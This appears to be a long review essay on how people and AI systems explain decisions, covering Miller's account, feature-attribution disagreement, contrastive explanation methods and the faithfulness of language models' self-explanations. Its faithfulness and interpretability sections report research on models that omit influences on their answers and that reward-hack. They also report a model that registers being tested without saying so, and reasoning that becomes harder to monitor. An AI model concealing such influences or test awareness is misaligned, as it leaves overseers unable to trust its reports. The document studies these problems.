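- EX2 requires the cited fact to be a cause wherever the listener thinks it might be true. A thatched house burns down in a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, doesn't know whether thatch, drought or some combination of them causes fires. "Because the roof was thatched" may be exactly what he needs to hear. EX2 rules it out because he considers it possible that only the drought mattered.
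- EX3 forbids anything superfluous. Two flatmates each drank some of Bob's milk, and either could have emptied the carton alone. Naming one would satisfy EX3, but Bob wants to confront everyone responsible, so naming both is better unless the longer answer takes too much effort.
- EX4 requires the fact to be news. Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross with him. He knows that his lateness is one reason but wonders whether Charlie also minds that he forgot their birthday. "Because you were late" tells him nothing new on its face, but he can infer that the birthday wasn't the problem, since otherwise the speaker would have mentioned it.

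The objection to EX2 is weaker than the other two, because an answer that fails EX2 can still be what Halpern and Pearl call a partial explanation. The case of Charlie is more serious, because Bob learns something from a fact he already knew only by thinking about what the speaker left out, and Halpern and Pearl's definition does not include a speaker.

### What the model takes for granted

Still, the model does not derive the causes themselves from communication. Whether "because I was in Rome" is true depends on whether Rome was an actual cause. Harding and colleagues need a neutral definition of actual cause that counts both the sun and the salon when either would have been enough, which rules out Halpern's 2015 definition. They also assume that the speaker already knows everything about what happened, so the model does not cover the investigator's work in the ashes.

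Harding and colleagues leave determining causes in Miller's first stage but move selection into communication, roughly where Hilton had it. They think the experts in Hanson's road accident give different explanations because they are talking to different people, whereas van Fraassen's approach implies that the experts differ over what is relevant. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, she would be wrong to talk about haemorrhage, whatever her profession.

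But people also select causes when nobody is listening, as the entomologist does when she tells no one about the eight legs. Harding and colleagues reply that looking for an explanation means trying to become able to answer a "why?" question from an imagined listener with similar goals. The imagined listener may be unnecessary. The workshop's owner could play the manipulation game herself, conclude that she should put a guard on the grinder, and therefore think of the spark as the cause. The derivation requires only someone with a use for the answer, who will often be another person but doesn't have to be.

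Two of its assumptions also limit how far it can replace Miller's social process. The model assumes a perfectly cooperative speaker, so it does not yet cover the used-car salesman or designers who want users to trust a system. The speaker's formula does not require the message to be true. Truth matters only because false beliefs usually lead the listener to worse decisions, so a speaker who followed the formula would choose a falsehood if it led the listener to a better decision.

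### Explanations that two people build

In the model, Alice gives one answer to one question. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues start from longer exchanges in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021). They object to accounts in which the explainee passively receives an explanation, and argue that the two people *co-construct* it. The explainer watches how well the explainee is following (*monitoring*) and adjusts the help accordingly (*scaffolding*). The explainee steers by asking questions or looking puzzled. What is being explained can change during the exchange.

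Suppose the owner asks why her workshop burned down, and the investigator tells her that a spark from the grinder landed on sawdust. The owner objects that the grinder has thrown sparks for years. She has introduced a foil that the investigator had not considered, and they now discuss why this spark started a fire when the earlier ones didn't. The owner remembers that the extractor fan broke on Monday. The investigator realises that the sawdust must have been building up since then, and they agree that the broken fan is the explanation.

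In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for DARPA's programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) came to a similar view of how systems should explain themselves. They describe explanation as a "co-adaptive dialog process", in which person and machine each adjust to the other. They credit Ford and Brézillon with arguing in the 1990s that explaining is a kind of cooperative problem solving, and they borrow from research on how teams coordinate. Team members depend on *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. They have to build it, watch for signs that it has broken down and repair it. Explaining something a listener already understands can make her doubt that she understood it.

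Mueller and colleagues also point out that researchers running experiments on explainable AI often leave users to explain the system to themselves, but don't acknowledge this. These users have to work out causes from whatever the system displays, which is cognitive work by Miller's definition.

Rohlfing and colleagues propose a way of thinking about explanation and support it with research on conversation and teamwork. They did not test whether people understand more when they co-construct an explanation, though researchers have since tried this with language models. People clearly do co-construct explanations, so the question is whether Miller's account can accommodate such exchanges.

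Miller defines the social process as a transfer of knowledge from explainer to explainee. This suggests that knowledge passes in only one direction, which the owner's remark about the fan shows is wrong. The rest of his survey doesn't depend on that assumption. In his arthropod dialogue, each question changes what is being explained, and he expects people to argue about explanations, as Walton's model allows. Rohlfing and colleagues have a good objection to the word "transfer", and to any system whose designers took it literally.

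They are stronger evidence against the idea that the processes come in order. When the investigator arrived, she thought she had finished determining the causes. The owner's objection made her look for another cause, and the evidence for it came from their conversation. The two processes can't be assigned to different people either, because the owner helped to find the cause and the investigator had to revise her own understanding. Doctors routinely work this way. They ask a patient questions, offer a tentative explanation, and learn from the reply that it can't be right.

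A distinction can still be useful when it doesn't separate steps in time. For any cause that comes up in the conversation, one can ask whether it contributed to the fire and whether it answers what the owner wants to know. If the investigator blames a wiring fault that never occurred, she has the facts wrong and should go back and inspect the wires. Blaming the oxygen is factually correct, but she still needs to find out what puzzles the owner, and inspecting the workshop again won't help with that.

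Identifying a true cause and telling someone what they need to know can each succeed without the other. In Hilton's watch experiment, people still believed that the hammer broke the watch after this had stopped being worth saying. The used-car salesman's story about expensive petrol was just what the buyer wanted to know, but it was false. The broken fan was both a true cause and worth mentioning, and it was broken regardless of who mentioned it.

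That distinction differs slightly from Miller's because it puts selection with the second question. Whether a cause is worth citing depends on what someone wants to know or do. That person may be the explainer herself, so Miller was right that people can select causes without talking to anyone. But when she is explaining to someone else, she can't finish selecting until she knows what the listener is asking, and she may find that out only by giving an answer that fails.

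## Can an AI system determine the causes of its own decisions?

Some AI systems can read the causes of their decisions from their own models, whereas the owner of the burnt workshop had to infer the cause of the fire from what was left. Miller wrote that finding the causes is in many cases the easiest part of explanation in AI, because the underlying models contain them in a form that people understand and a program can read. He also assumed that an agent explaining its own decision is certain of the causes. Neither claim is true of neural networks in general.

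### Programs that can look up their reasons

Miller's assumption works best for agents that follow explicit rules and for planners, which are programs that work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. One of his examples is a robot on a search-and-rescue mission, whose goals include searching, supplying first-aid packages and returning to refuel. If it turns back halfway through a search, it can look up the reason, because its program contains the goal of refuelling, the fuel level and the rule that links them. A programmer who doubts the answer can set the fuel level to full, run the planner again and see whether the robot still turns back. This tests the cause directly, whereas people investigating a fire can only imagine what would have happened without the spark.

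Miller proposed that explanations come from a second, more abstract model rather than straight from the program that made the decision. He thought it "non-trivial" to work out why an image is in group A and not group B by using the algorithm that put it there. The second model, a *model of self* used only for explanation, would record, for example, when the system detected a property and when it settled on a category. Miller thought that even a decision tree, which people can usually read, could have one. To explain how the agent knows that spiders have eight legs, the model of self would need a further part that covered the system's training.

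Miller allowed the model of self to be an approximation, which makes it harder to be certain that it gives the real causes of a decision. For example, it might record that the classifier recognised a spider by its eight legs when the classifier had responded to a web in the background. The resulting explanation would be clear but wrong. Somebody has to check the model of self against the classifier, which requires another way of finding the causes.

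An engineer can read every number in a neural network and rerun the network with any input changed, so something like Railton's ideal explanatory text already exists. But there may be billions of numbers, and none of them is labelled "legs". The difficulty is that nobody has a description of the computation in terms that a person could use.

### What does feature attribution compute?

A common substitute is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. LIME, from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In principle, it adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages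 the change each feature makes to the output.

Adding a feature requires a starting point, or *reference*. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "spider" if an animal has eight legs and no wings, and 0 otherwise. The reference is a beetle, with six legs and two wings. Giving the beetle eight legs leaves the output at 0, because it still has wings. Removing the wings then raises the output to 1. In the opposite order, changing the legs raises the output. Averaged over the two orders, each feature therefore contributes 0.5.

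Other reasonable calculations give different scores for the same decision:

| Calculation | Legs | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, compared with a beetle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give the spider one of the beetle's features and measure the fall | 1 | 1 |
| Give the beetle one of the spider's features and measure the rise | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, compared with a wingless ant | 1 | 0 |

None of these is a mistake. In the last row, wings get no credit because the ant has none either. The reference works much like a foil, since changing it changes which feature makes the difference. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference among five choices that define an attribution method. They argue that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually badly posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions.

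Correlated features create another problem. In Miller's table of arthropods, only spiders have eight legs and only spiders have eight eyes. If a classifier uses only the number of legs, *marginal* SHAP gives the eyes a score of 0, because replacing them with the eyes of other animals doesn't change the output. *Conditional* SHAP fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. When the only known feature is eight eyes, it fills in eight legs, so the eyes get as much credit as the legs.

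Someone who wants to know what caused the label should prefer the marginal version here. But that version tests the classifier on animals that don't exist, such as one with eight legs and two eyes. A real network may behave strangely on inputs unlike any in its training data. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between methods to correlated features and features that work in combination. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods measure associations, which reveal causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

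### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They minded when the methods listed different top features, ranked them differently or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction, but not when only the raw scores differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

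The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom an algorithm had labelled as high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more about a network that classified news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position.

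LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. But two other methods that scored individual pixels showed essentially no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

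Later studies have found the same problem in other forms. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the whole dataset, but LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Some variation is noise, because LIME and the sampling version of SHAP use random samples and give slightly different scores each time. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping a numerical feature such as age into bands. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the feature ranking more than the grouping did.

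Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the method the same and varied the model. Across 24 datasets, pairs of models that made the same predictions had substantially different attributions 35.4% of the time. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high risk, but the main factor is prior convictions for one and age for the other. Both attributions may be correct, since two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. The defendant therefore learns why *this model* rated him as high risk, which may be a poor guide to why he is likely to reoffend.

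Krishna and colleagues suspected that as models become more complex, different methods produce "differently false explanations". Sarpong and Commey would say that the methods often answer different questions. They clearly do in the spider example. But a loan applicant who sees a list of scores doesn't know which question they answer, so the disagreement matters to her either way.

### A model of the model

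*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) argues that the word "explanation" is part of the problem, because most XAI methods produce something closer to a simplified scientific model. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows these limits can use it safely. Similarly, a simple approximation of a neural network can be accurate near one input and misleading elsewhere.

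They use Miller's arthropod example to illustrate the problem. Someone believes that an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee. If she learns it has three wings, she will probably assume it lost one and still call it a bee. If she learns it has two, she may decide it is a fly. No single score for "wings" can represent both reactions, because the effect of a change depends on its size.

Mittelstadt and colleagues see a use for such approximations, which they compare to a do-it-yourself kit. An expert can use one to answer her own what-if questions and construct contrastive explanations. A lay user would need to know where the approximation stops working, and XAI researchers had seldom tested this. Their objection goes further than Miller's complaint about displaying a causal chain, because the user of an approximation may not start with the right chain.

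### Do language models report what influenced them?

A language model can describe its reasons in words, so a user may not need a list of scores. But the model generates this description the same way it generates any other text, and it may not match what produced the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They gave models each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

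The test is persuasive because it establishes a cause by intervention, but it checks for only one influence, which the researchers planted. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out everything else that influenced its answer. A hint also lets a model reach an answer without working through the problem, so the result may not carry over to questions that require long reasoning. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* (2025), a review of recent research, reports evidence that reading a model's reasoning is still an effective way to monitor it when a task requires several real steps.

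Training can make models more likely to disclose some influences on their decisions. The same review describes a method that trains them to acknowledge *reward hacking*, scoring well through a shortcut that the designers didn't intend. The method reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%, but it addressed only one kind of behaviour, which researchers had to know about before they could train models to admit it.

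Researchers usually can't plant every influence in advance, so some compare a model's explanation with feature attributions. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used this comparison to train models whose explanations drew on the same parts of the input as their answers. The improvement carried over to new subjects but mostly disappeared when the researchers measured it with a different attribution method. When they ranked the same sets of explanations for 10,880 questions using LIME and a gradient-based method, the top-ranked explanation was the same only about 20% of the time. An explanation can therefore count as faithful on one measure and not on another, which is another instance of the disagreement problem.

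### Tracing the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is a more direct attempt to work out what computation happens inside a network. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with components that were easier to interpret and drew an *attribution graph* of how those components affected one another. They then tested such graphs by suppressing or activating the corresponding patterns in the original network.

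The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other computed the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

The reply explains well why 36 + 59 = 95, but it doesn't describe how the model found the answer. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, uses the term *justification* for an account that shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it. The model presumably learned to give this justification from people's descriptions of addition, whereas it developed its own method of adding during training, with no text to copy.

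Researchers could expose the mismatch only because they had traced the mechanism, and such tracing is often impossible. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, researchers had replicated attribution graphs on several models, but the graphs explained only a minority of prompts. Even a successful graph describes the replacement components, which only approximate the network.

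By the end of 2025, some researchers no longer had a full account of neural networks as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but increasingly needed interpretability to understand and catch misaligned behaviour in current models. The team now focuses more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

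One promising alternative is to translate a network's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model. The first turns an *activation*, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point, into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. They trained both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description had to contain information about the original state.

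They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was in a test without mentioning this in its output. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the rate of such signs exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and that on seven of them the model never mentioned being in a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary use, where any such signs should be false alarms, so a rate just above 5% would be weak evidence by itself. More convincingly, the signs changed as the researchers predicted when they made the tests more realistic or altered the model's internal state directly.

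The audit also traced the model's occasional, unexplained replies in Russian to some malformed fine-tuning data. A full record of the network's activity during one of those replies might not have revealed this cause, because it lay in the training. The question of how the agent knows that spiders have eight legs is also about learning, and Miller wanted the model of self to cover learning so that the agent could answer such questions.

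Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A false detail might survive if it doesn't make the numbers harder to reconstruct, so they checked their findings with independent methods. A description of what a network represents can only suggest a cause. A model can represent the fact that it is being tested without that fact affecting its answer, so researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

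Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their evaluations, it identified intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than earlier versions did.

Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models no longer need written reasoning to solve hard problems, that reasoning will less often be a dependable record of how they reached their answers.

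### Explaining before anyone knows the causes

A language model can immediately give a clear, suitably worded answer to "why did you do that?" even when neither it nor anyone else has established the causes. In Miller's terms, it can take part in the social process of explanation without the cognitive process that is supposed to supply the explanation's content.

The user canneasily tell whether an explanation is faithful, because she judges it by whether it is *plausible*, meaning that it fits what she already believes and sounds like a reason. The account of carrying the 1 seems plausible to her because she would add the numbers that way herself. A true account of the two parallel paths would probably seem less convincing. People can even be satisfied by explanations with almost no content, so asking users whether an explanation is good doesn't measure its faithfulness.

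Researchers can make the same mistake. In a well-known 2009 demonstration, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to emotion, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of statistical tests. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that feature attribution, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random and which have no learned reasons to find. They recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

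A tester can check a language model's explanation of its own decision by changing the cause it cites. If a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's income, the tester can raise the income, leave everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application, the explanation is doubtful, though income could have contributed if another factor was enough by itself for a rejection. If the decision changes, income made a difference, but the tester won't know whether the model would also have approved the original application under a different name.

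## How do AI systems select which causes to give?

Designers who know what caused a system's decision still have to choose which causes to show users. When Miller surveyed the field, most systems scored features for importance and showed those with the highest scores. He knew of no study that had used people's biases, such as their preference for abnormal causes, to select causes. Researchers have since built many systems that instead select causes that explain why the system made one decision rather than another.

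### What a list of important features can miss

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, imagines a program that labels a picture of a bird as a crow. Someone who asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie already knows that it is a bird, so its beak and feathers won't help her. Its colour will, but a list of important features can bury it. Suppose the program adds up points for each label, with these invented scores:

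| Feature | Points for "crow" | Points for "magpie" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Feathers | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Feet | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All-black colouring | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The three features that contribute most to "crow" contribute just as much to "magpie". A longer list would include the colour, but the user would have to know to ignore everything above it. Subtracting one column from the other leaves only the colour. SHAP would give the same answer with a magpie as the reference, so scoring methods can produce contrastive explanations when they use the right comparison.

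People make this kind of selection without being told to. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. The explainers mentioned fewer features and focused on those that set the category apart.

The medical expert system MYCIN let users ask "Why didn't you do X?", and later studies found that users of other systems wanted to ask such questions too. But Miller found few systems that computed the difference between fact and foil. If a system explains each in full instead, the user has to work out how they differ.

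### Defining the difference

Miller extended Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause to cover contrasts. A *contrastive cause* is a pair of events, one from what happened and one from a hypothetical case in which the foil happened instead. Simplified slightly, his conditions are:

- The first event is at least part of an actual cause of the fact.
- The foil did not happen.
- In some situation that the model allows, the second event is at least part of an actual cause of the foil.
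- The two events give different values to every variable they mention, which is his version of Lipton's Difference Condition.
- No larger pair would meet the other conditions.

He applies this to why the arthropod classifier labelled an image a bee rather than a fly. One contrastive cause is having a stinger rather than none, and another is having four wings rather than two. Having six legs is an actual cause of the label "bee", because no animal with a different number of legs matches the table's row for bees. But it is not a contrastive cause, because a fly also has six legs.

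Either difference answers the question, but changing only one would not make the program classify the bee as a fly. Without its stinger the animal would still have four wings, which matches nothing in the table, so the program would output "unknown". Miller proves that changing all the contrastive causes together produces the foil, provided they are consistent with one another. This matters to someone who wants a different result. A loan applicant who hears about one real difference between herself and a successful applicant may correct it and be refused again.

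The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" means only "Why P and not Q?", so a contrastive question is an ordinary question about a combined fact. Lipton replied that the two questions need different answers, and Miller illustrates this with the example of a bee. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings can't say everything that makes it a bee, but can explain why it isn't a fly.

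The definition doesn't determine whether to cite the stinger or the wings, so picking one difference requires another criterion, as with the spider and the beetle.

Miller also defined a contrastive *explanation*, which has to tell the explainee something she didn't know. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) showed that very poor explanations can satisfy this definition. In one example, lightning is enough to start a forest fire, while a dropped match would start one only if somebody had also spilled benzine. The explainee knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match there was benzine as well. If she asks why there was a fire rather than no fire, the answer that nobody dropped a match satisfies Miller's definition.

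McAreavey and Liu trace the problem to Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, which Miller had used and Halpern later revised. They offer two repaired versions based on newer definitions. Under both, the lightning counts as an explanation and the absence of a match does not, although the fire can still explain itself. Both versions keep Miller's general scheme, in which a contrastive explanation combines an explanation of the fact with an explanation of the foil and keeps what differs, so the quality of the result depends on the definition of explanation used.

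### Training a small tree to recognise the foil

Miller's definition needs a causal model with known functions, which a trained classifier doesn't come with. van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, approximated the classifier with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features that ends in a label. Their method works roughly as follows:

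1. Take the classifier's output as the fact and choose a foil.
2. Collect or generate other examples and label them with the classifier's own outputs.
3. Train a tree to separate the foil from everything else, giving more weight to examples that resemble the one in question.
4. Find the endpoint that this example reaches in the tree, and the nearest endpoint labelled as the foil.
5. Report the questions that separate the two.

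In Miller's table, only beetles have two eyes, so a tree that recognises beetles needs to check only that feature. If asked why an image is a spider and not a beetle, this method would therefore cite the eyes, whereas Miller's agent cited the legs. If asked why an image is a beetle and not a spider, it would need a tree that recognises spiders, and any of four features would be enough. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the question can change the answer. Their method selects whatever identifies the foil most simply, which a user may not be able to check without a magnifying glass.

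They tested it with four kinds of classifier on three standard datasets with four to 13 features each. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees matched the classifiers' outputs with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. For some classifiers that predicted diabetes, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. The nearest endpoint can also cover few examples or often misclassify them. A more distant endpoint might give a longer explanation that holds more generally.

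The researchers had not yet tested the explanations on users, and their sample dialogue suggests why they needed to. The system labels an iris "Setosa" and says that to be "Versicolor" it would need petals no more than 0.8 cm wide. This seems to swap the two flowers, since every Setosa in the iris dataset has petals at most 0.6 cm wide and every Versicolor has petals at least 1 cm wide. A botanist would notice the error, but most people would probably accept the answer because it is short, clear and contrastive.

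### Contrast inside a language model

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, looked for the contrast inside the network. One of their examples is a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies. The model turns a biography into a list of numbers, **h**. For each occupation it has another list, **w**, and it scores the occupation by multiplying the two lists together item by item and adding up the results. To compare two occupations, the researchers subtract one list from the other:

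**u** = **w**(fact) − **w**(foil)

The model prefers the fact to the foil whenever **u** · **h** is above zero. Any part of **h** at right angles to **u** affects both scores equally, so they discard it and keep only the part that lies along **u**. They then hide some words, or remove a concept from **h**, and measure how far the balance between the two labels shifts:

change = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] before − the same fraction after

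Suppose the model predicts that a man is a dentist. His biography mentions a medical center and the specialty "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery". The probabilities below are invented, and the last two columns show the results of applying the formula to them.

| Words hidden | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Change, foil "surgeon" | Change, foil "accountant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
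| "Oral and Maxillofacial" | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| "Medical Center" | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.19 |

The medical center helps to explain why the model didn't choose "accountant", but not why it didn't choose "surgeon".

The researchers found a real case of this in a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models often take a shortcut and answer "follows" when the first sentence contains all the main words of the second. When the researchers removed information about this overlap, the balance shifted by 0.433 with "neither" as the foil, but by only 0.006 with "contradicts". The shortcut therefore helped the model choose "follows" over "neither" but had almost no effect on its choice between "follows" and "contradicts". A single importance score for overlap would have hidden this difference. However, if removing a concept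 changes nothing, this shows only that the last layer didn't use it, and an earlier layer may have.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended the idea to models that predict the next word, where any other word could be the foil. Hiding the input words one at a time can be too slow when the text is long and there are many foils, so the researchers also used gradients, which estimate how much each word matters without removing it.

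### Turning the user's alternative into a rule

Many planning and scheduling programs search for the best plan that obeys a set of rules. The rules and the goal together determine the plan, but there may be far too many rules to list. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2025) uses the foil to choose which rules to give. Its method, X-MILP, applies to problems in which the goal and the rules are linear formulas and some variables must be whole numbers. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2026) presents a new version, LLMxMIP, which also handles some non-linear problems and uses a language model to write the explanation.

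One of their examples is a program that plans a degree for a student who wants to become a software engineer. The degree lasts six semesters and begins in autumn. The program puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4. LLMxMIP then takes these steps:

1. It turns her alternative into a rule that Programming Fundamentals must be in semester 4.
2. It adds a rule that the new plan must be at least as good as the original.
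3. It checks whether any plan can obey these two rules and all the ordinary ones. If none can, it finds a *minimal conflicting set*, a group of rules that contradict one another but would stop doing so if any one of them were dropped.
4. It links the rules in this set that concern the same decisions and labels each with a ready-made sentence. The researchers call the result a *graph of reasons*.
5. It gives the graph to a language model, which writes the answer.

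X-MILP works the same way but shows the user the graph itself. The graph is always connected. If it had separate pieces, the rules in each piece could be obeyed without affecting the others, so all the rules could be obeyed together and there would be no conflict to explain.

The set for the student's question contains eight ordinary rules as well as her own. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, so she must take it by semester 5. Before that she needs one of two other programming subjects, both of which run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals first. If she took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, the next spring would be semester 6, which is too late.

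In other cases, the alternative is possible but leads to a worse plan, and the rule from step 2 appears in the conflicting set. If there is no conflict, the user's alternative is just as good as the program's. For example, the student could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 3 without any loss. When the researchers gave a language model only the plan and the data and asked why the subject wasn't in semester 3, its answer was that taking it then would violate the timing of prerequisites. The question implied that there was a reason, so the model produced one. LLMxMIP finds no conflict and can report that the student's idea would work.

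Lera-Leri and colleagues timed X-MILP on 1,440 scheduling problems, with eight types of question for each. It took a median of 3.3 seconds to find a conflicting set, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem, and more than three-quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. X-MILP was much slower on some problems about choosing the winning bids in an auction. For one type of medium-sized auction, it took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as finding the winners.

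To test the written explanations, Lera-Leri and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o either the graph or a plain list of the same rules. They compared 65 pairs of explanations for degree plans and 65 for project schedules.

| | Degree plans: graph | Degree plans: list | Schedules: graph | Schedules: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
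| Years of education needed to read it | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The graph made no difference when there were fewer than five reasons. GPT-4o was a leading model when the researchers ran the test in March 2025, but newer models reason much better and may need less help. According to the readability formula in the last row, reading the explanation of a first-year student's degree plan requires more than 20 years of education. The researchers intend to test the explanations on students.

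They consider these explanations "selected" in Miller's sense because no rule in the set is superfluous. But people usually give one or two causes, and this answer had eight. One was that nobody can take the same subject twice. The conflict depends on that rule, just as the workshop fire depended on oxygen, but an adviser would never mention it. She would probably say, "You'd be too late for Operating Systems, which only runs in autumn." A minimal conflicting set shows which rules contribute to the conflict, but someone still has to decide which are worth telling the student.

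The set may also not be the only one, because a problem can have a huge number of minimal conflicting sets and the solver returns whichever it finds. Lera-Leri and colleagues compared their solver with an algorithm that always finds the smallest set. That algorithm took about 40,000 times as long on average, and its set was smaller by more than two rules in only 7% of cases. They sensibly kept the faster solver, but the other sets could still matter to the student. The university could resolve this conflict by letting her take Operating Systems in spring, but another conflict might still keep Programming Fundamentals out of semester 4.

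### Which foil does the user have in mind?

All these methods need a foil. In LLMxMIP, the user supplies the foil, but the question has to fit a template an expert has written for that kind of problem. Users of other systems may ask "why?" without stating a foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) lists this among the challenges for contrastive methods.

van der Waa and colleagues use the classifier's second most likely label as the foil, and admit that the user may have a different one in mind. The arthropod table shows how badly this can go. Suppose the classifier labels an image "fly", its second choice is "bee", and the user expected "beetle". The system explains that the animal has no stinger and only two wings. Both facts distinguish a fly from a bee, but both are also true of beetles, so the user learns nothing that helps her.

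Lipton's requirement that fact and foil have similar histories is a better clue to which foil someone means, and Miller suggests that people may use this similarity to work it out. "Why a crow rather than a magpie?" is a more likely question than "Why a crow rather than an emu?", so a system could begin with the alternatives that most resemble the fact. It still couldn't tell whether someone meant the bee or the beetle, since each differs from the fly in only one or two features.

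A robot can sometimes use its own discarded plan as the foil. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) consider a robot asked for "a drink" without being told which. It makes a plan for each available drink and compares the plans by cost, expected time and number of tasks. Their algorithm describes only the differences between the plans, so its accounts were shorter than those of an earlier algorithm that also repeated what the plans had in common. This helps a person who wants to know why the robot chose one drink over another, but not one who wonders why it didn't ask her first.

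The user may also be thinking of something the system could never have done. On Miller's definition, an impossible foil has no contrastive cause, so he recommends telling the user that it is impossible. The arthropod agent did this when the user asked why it hadn't chosen "octopus". Other questions compare two things that both happened, such as why the program labelled this image a fly but yesterday's a beetle. Miller calls yesterday's result a *surrogate* and defines such questions separately, because the explanation has to compare two inputs, or even two versions of the program.

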